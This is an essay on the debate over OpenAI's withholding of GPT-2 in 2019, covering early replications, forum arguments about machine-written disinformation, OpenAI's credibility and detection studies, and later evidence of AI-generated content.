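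On 13 June, Leahy announced that he would not release the model. He had talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, which left him better informed but still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, then changed his mind. Shlegeris argued that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

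He accepted that withholding such a weak model was largely symbolic, though he thought someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better one. He had also published a smaller model, PrettyBig, which was slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released at that point. Still, he was a determined critic of OpenAI's policy, and he changed his plans within a week because people reasoned with him. That is better evidence for the value of a practice run than any argument its defenders made in the threads.

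### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that it had talked to more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. That restraint ended within days, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published one in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University who described themselves as having no experience in language modelling, though a commenter pointed out that one of them had a peer-reviewed paper on language processing.

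Gokaslan and Cohen had an advantage that Leahy had lacked: they could adapt the code for Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 built by the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. They kept most of its settings. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that if two students could do it, so could an overwhelming number of other people. Language models were also the best tool known for detecting machine-written text, so they thought publishing theirs would help others detect it. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. OpenAI, for its part, complained that it often didn't know whom to approach at other organisations.

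Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether OpenGPT-2 was a real replication. One noted that it mostly scored a little worse than the original, and that the students had not tested it on the wide range of tasks GPT-2 was famous for. The creator of two of the test datasets replied that the scores were nearly equal and clearly better than those of OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model. A second training run by OpenAI might differ by as much through chance. The wider skills did remain untested, but a propagandist needs fluent text, and the copy was probably close enough for that.

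The price caused more confusion. Gokaslan and colleagues estimated the cost of training at about $50,000, and some readers took this as the cost of copying GPT-2, which encouraged the theory that withholding it had been marketing. Another commenter corrected them, saying that $50,000 was the price of one training run with the finished code. According to this commenter, the article had at first given $500,000 for the whole effort, including the experiments needed to find good settings, and the students had deleted that figure after a comment about it. The $500,000 would fit the low end of solomatov's guess from March, but it is hard to reconcile with the students' statement that they had barely changed Grover's settings, and one reader wondered whether it had been a typo. The $50,000 figure is firmer, and it is the relevant one for anyone who came later and could use the published code.

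The students paid neither sum, because Google had lent them the computing power through the same programme that helped Leahy. When a commenter asked how two master's students could get so much of it, the reply was that they had requested it. The May commenter had a point about brakes, since both of the copies that drew attention that summer depended on Google's hardware. Google could have refused, but had no particular reason to. Any such brake would also have soon lost its effect, since by 2024, as Willison noted, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20.

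AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats OpenGPT-2 as proof that a capable bad actor could have copied GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. That is true, but OpenAI had conceded this on the first day and had hoped only to limit the "initial set of organizations" that would publish a copy. By that standard, withholding worked for about six months, longer than Howard's minimum of a couple of months. At least five groups had a copy in that time, and none published a full-size one. Some of that delay may have come from the cost and difficulty of the work, and nobody can say how much came from OpenAI's example.

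After August, anyone could download OpenGPT-2, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer achieve its aim. OpenAI still withheld its full model for more than two months. In November it acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

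## Whether machine-written text would do harm

Many of the people who disagreed about withholding GPT-2 also disagreed about the more basic question of whether a program that writes fluent nonsense can hurt anyone. Plenty of people already lied online, and sceptics thought GPT-2 would only add to the amount of bad text. Worried commenters replied that the amount was the danger.

### Old lies in new quantities

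In May, a commenter wrote that people were "over-worried about fake material". Humans have always lied, the commenter argued, and have printed lies for as long as they have had printing. They fake screenshots of messages to defame one another, and newspapers sometimes run false stories they failed to check. The commenter thought people establish the truth by looking at where a claim comes from, and that a more polished lie doesn't change this.

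Another user asked what anyone could do with GPT-2 that they couldn't do with a human writer. Someone replied that GPT-2 was cheaper and faster, and that a propagandist would run out of people long before running out of rented computers. Somebody else said that running a propaganda department used to take a government or a large news organisation, but would now be "within the reach of 4chan", an anonymous forum known for trolling.

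In another reply, a commenter argued that generated text takes readers longer to check than photos do. You can often see at a glance that something is wrong with a photo, but you may have to read several paragraphs of generated text and then look up what else the "author" has written. The commenter called this "a denial-of-service attack on human comprehension", after the practice of knocking out a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. The commenter thought experts would still spot fakes in technical subjects, but had little hope for politics, where most people are just stating opinions.

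Readers can still check where a claim comes from, but checking takes as long as ever, while generating text takes almost no effort. They can protect themselves by ignoring strangers, but an open forum wouldn't last long if they did. One user in May was not worried, arguing that anyone who cares about quality already relies on human editors.

In February, one Hacker News commenter expected a "debatepocolypse" in which spammers filled every forum with "reasonable sounding gibberish". Another predicted a "content crisis" within ten years, and a third thought bots would push junk sites to the top of Google's results by writing long pages full of the right keywords. In May, a commenter guessed that the internet would become worthless once about 40% of its content came from AI. More optimistic commenters thought all this generated text might teach people to read more critically.

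### The "mind control" argument

In the August thread on Hacker News, a commenter argued that OpenAI's fears made sense only if it believed that most people were mimics, who ignore their own experience and adopt whatever opinion they see most often. In that case, anyone who could fake enough messages of support would have immense power. The commenter said that by refusing to release GPT-2, OpenAI was in effect claiming to have built a "mind control device" that worked only on "lesser minds" and not on its own researchers. The commenter found this elitist and compared it to the theory that people had voted for Brexit because of Twitter.

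Someone who had read everything they could find from OpenAI on the subject didn't remember any such claim and asked for a source. The commenter quoted OpenAI's warning, in its February announcement, that new technologies were making disinformation cheaper and that the public would need to become more sceptical. The commenter took this to mean that the whole population had to change its behaviour before GPT-2 would be safe. The commenter also rejected OpenAI's comparison with deepfakes, arguing that deepfakes gave people a new ability because putting a celebrity's face into a video used to take skills that most people lack. GPT-2 was "merely a capability of scale", since anyone can already write a lie.

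One person replied that OpenAI had built something more like a nuclear reactor, which somebody else could turn into a bomb, and didn't have to explain why it hadn't blown itself up. Another denied that the theory was elitist, since it applied to everyone. This person said that everyone they had ever known would probably think slavery was fine if they had been born in Greece 2,000 years ago. The original commenter answered that the other person was confusing a lifetime's experience with reading comments that bots may have written. That seems right, since the Greeks formed their views on slavery over a lifetime in a society that practiced it.

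A third reply was harder to dismiss. This user said they had adopted nearly all their opinions by seeing them online and reasoning about which to accept. If a flood of bad opinions had buried the good ones, they would have become "a different person". This argument applies even to careful readers, since they can only choose among the opinions they come across.

The "mind control" commenter also overstated what OpenAI had to believe. They wrote that GPT-2 could change anything only if a majority of people decided political questions purely by the volume of anonymous comments. But a small minority can decide a close vote, and fake comments can also have an effect by misleading the few people whose job is to report public opinion.

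A commenter in August was at first amused by OpenAI's decision but came to think that machine-written text could do harm by faking public opinion. The commenter wrote that news stories often depend on how many people are tweeting about something. Somebody could run hundreds of accounts that talked to one another until their view looked like a consensus, and the New York Times might then report that thousands of people wanted an activist to resign. In November, another user added that journalists and marketers rely on software that adds up the sentiment in comments, so bots could mislead them without convincing any readers.

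None of this had visibly happened yet. When an August commenter claimed that misuses of machine learning were "proliferating without limits", another asked where. The second commenter had seen better translation and some fake celebrity porn, and found that stories about Russian bots usually proved unfounded when investigated. Somebody replied by asking whether they would know if they were reading a generated comment. They probably wouldn't, but that would be equally true if nobody had misused anything, so it isn't evidence of harm. Another user didn't mind reading text by bots, "as long as I didn't waste time talking back".

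### Trying the full model

When OpenAI released the full model in November, Hacker News users could finally test it themselves. Many just played with it. One had it complete lines for a fantasy game, in which a mutated rat crept up in a filthy sewer and cunningly said, "I am the rat." A long stretch of the thread was about whether OpenAI's code was readable, and two of its employees joined in to defend their work.

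One tester gave GPT-2 the prompt "Is borrow checking unique to Rust? Probably not. But". Borrow checking is how Rust, a programming language, catches certain memory errors before a program runs. The best of several attempts recommended a library called RustBinder, which didn't yet support Rust's own standard library, and gave a fake link to its code. The tester was "not impressed at all". The text reminded another user of a middle manager dodging a technical question. A third found it meaningless but hard to tell from the real thing at a glance, and wondered whether such text would take over content farms, which publish cheaply made pages to attract search traffic and don't need them to answer a reader's question.

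The longest dispute about a sample was over a biography of a climber named Jain Kim. In GPT-2's text, she climbed five 8,000-metre peaks in the Swiss Alps within 24 hours and made the first ascent of K2, described as both the second highest mountain in the world and the third highest in Europe. The user who posted it asked whether anybody who wasn't into climbing could tell that it was fake. Several people could, including one non-climber who pointed out that the tallest peak in the Alps is 4,808 metres high and another who pointed out that the text gave K2 two different heights and locations. The poster got annoyed, accused them of boasting that they were better educated than a neural network, and asked how many adults know how high the tallest peaks are.

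One reader admitted that they had thought about checking the biography for inconsistencies but couldn't be bothered. This is more telling than the list of errors, because the people who found those errors were looking for them after the poster had said the text was fake, whereas someone who comes across the same biography on an ordinary website gets no warning.

Another sample contained errors that common sense couldn't catch. A user gave the model two sentences from a real abstract about yeast genetics, and it continued in good scientific English about genes that don't exist, such as ODU1 and ODO2. One commenter remarked that the model had learned what gene names look like but couldn't be expected to distinguish real ones from invented ones.

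The most worried commenter in the thread thought the full model was still too weak for fake news, but even the smaller ones were good enough for spam, trolling and astroturfing, which means faking widespread public support. The commenter expected "a flash flood" of comments of one to three sentences, which could change how public opinion looked. Real people would then reply and keep the argument going. As evidence, the commenter cited SubSimulatorGPT2, a section of Reddit where GPT-2 bots write all the posts and comments. The longer posts there became incoherent, but the short comments were "effectively indistinguishable" from human ones.

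Another commenter doubted that generated propaganda would achieve much, since a cause's opponents already dismiss its propaganda as nonsense and its supporters already agree with it. Others replied that some propaganda is meant only to stir up existing supporters or to change which issues feel urgent, and that it can do either without changing anyone's mind.

One user suggested that models would soon be able to write students' essays. Several sceptics called this very far off, and one thought it would take human-level intelligence. About three years later, students were using ChatGPT to write essays.

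### What OpenAI measured

In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain then ran a follow-up in which nobody picked the samples.

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how Kreps and McCain measured the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The three larger versions of GPT-2 each produced 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and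 clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a credibility score between 1 and 10.

| Parameters | Mean credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance with this many readers, although the full model produced more stories with very high scores. OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to release the full model because the difference was small.

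That is sensible, but the survey compared each model with the next size down. It could show that the full model added little to a risk the public already faced, but not that the 774-million-parameter model had been safe to release. The researchers also tested the three sizes one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed a little.

The score of 6.91 works out at about 3 out of 4 on each question, though the worried November commenter took it as a sign that the full model wasn't good enough for fake news. Kreps and McCain gave no score for a real article on the same scale, so the result doesn't show how far the model's text fell short of one.

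The readers' explanations are more relevant to the quarrel over the climber. Many couldn't follow the logic of their story, and one complained that theirs described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But people who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said they thought a machine had written it. That possibility would hardly have occurred to most people in 2019, so the result reflects the readers of the time as well as GPT-2. The survey also covered only news stories on a single subject, not the short comments that worried Hacker News, and people who find a story credible don't necessarily change their minds because of it.

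The detection results were worse news than they looked. OpenAI's detector was right about 95% of the time, but in August the company had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a forum receives a million comments, bots write 10,000 of them, and the detector is wrong about 5% of comments of either kind:

Bot comments it catches: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

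Human comments it wrongly flags: 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

More than four in five of the flagged comments would come from real people. But if the detector were 99.9% accurate, it would catch 9,990 bot comments and wrongly flag only 990 human ones.

Short comments are even harder to detect. OpenAI got its 95% on passages of several hundred words, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than many forum comments. So the detector was weakest on the kind of text the November commenter most feared. *Release Strategies* therefore recommended also checking information around the text, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. This is close to what the May sceptic had said about provenance, except that the platform does the checking instead of the reader.

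Another of OpenAI's partners, a centre for the study of terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four extremist ideologies. The resulting models used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the intended ideology. An existing detector missed most of their output but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one network would be grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could make such a model, but it didn't test the commenters' question of whether the propaganda would win anyone over.

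OpenAI based its statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" mainly on monitoring public forums. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It saw no sign that anyone was building tools for spam or phishing. OpenAI concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought, which counts against the commenters who had worried most about script kiddies. Monitoring forums reveals much less about governments, which don't discuss their plans there, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

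### The forecasts since then

GPT-2's writing passed as genuine in at least one public consultation. In October 2019, before the full release, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance. Weiss was running an experiment and later withdrew the comments, but he had shown that the people worried about short comments were right about what the model could do.

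As far as is publicly known, hardly anyone followed his example with GPT-2. Machine-written text became common later. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the most recent ones as machine-written. The share had climbed steeply after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is rough, but the true share is probably above the 40% at which the May commenter expected the internet to become worthless. The internet hasn't become worthless, perhaps partly because few people see most of these articles. Graphite found that Google's results still consisted mainly of human writing.

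Influence operations have also used language models much as the August convert imagined. In June 2025 OpenAI described a network, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies to them. The network generated comments criticising a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. But OpenAI saw little sign that AI had brought such operations a larger audience. This gives the sceptics some support, since fake posts and replies still have to get people's attention.

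The full GPT-2 was free to download for three years before ChatGPT appeared, and machine-written text didn't flood the forums in that time. Making text easy to generate was therefore not enough to cause a flood, and it is hard to blame GPT-2 for what later models did. OpenAI had expected something like this, writing in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent. *Release Strategies* also warned that an easy public interface could make them available to unskilled people. OpenAI later built the most popular such interface, ChatGPT. Even so, in surprisetalk's thread of April 2026, SilverSlash still listed GPT-2 among the company's overhyped warnings.

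In August 2019, a Hacker News commenter guessed that "that sounds like an AI wrote it" would become an insult, meaning predictable and content-free. The site now bans generated comments, on the grounds that it is for conversation between humans, so the remark is also an accusation of breaking the rules there. Moderators were already telling users that generated comments were banned in December 2022.
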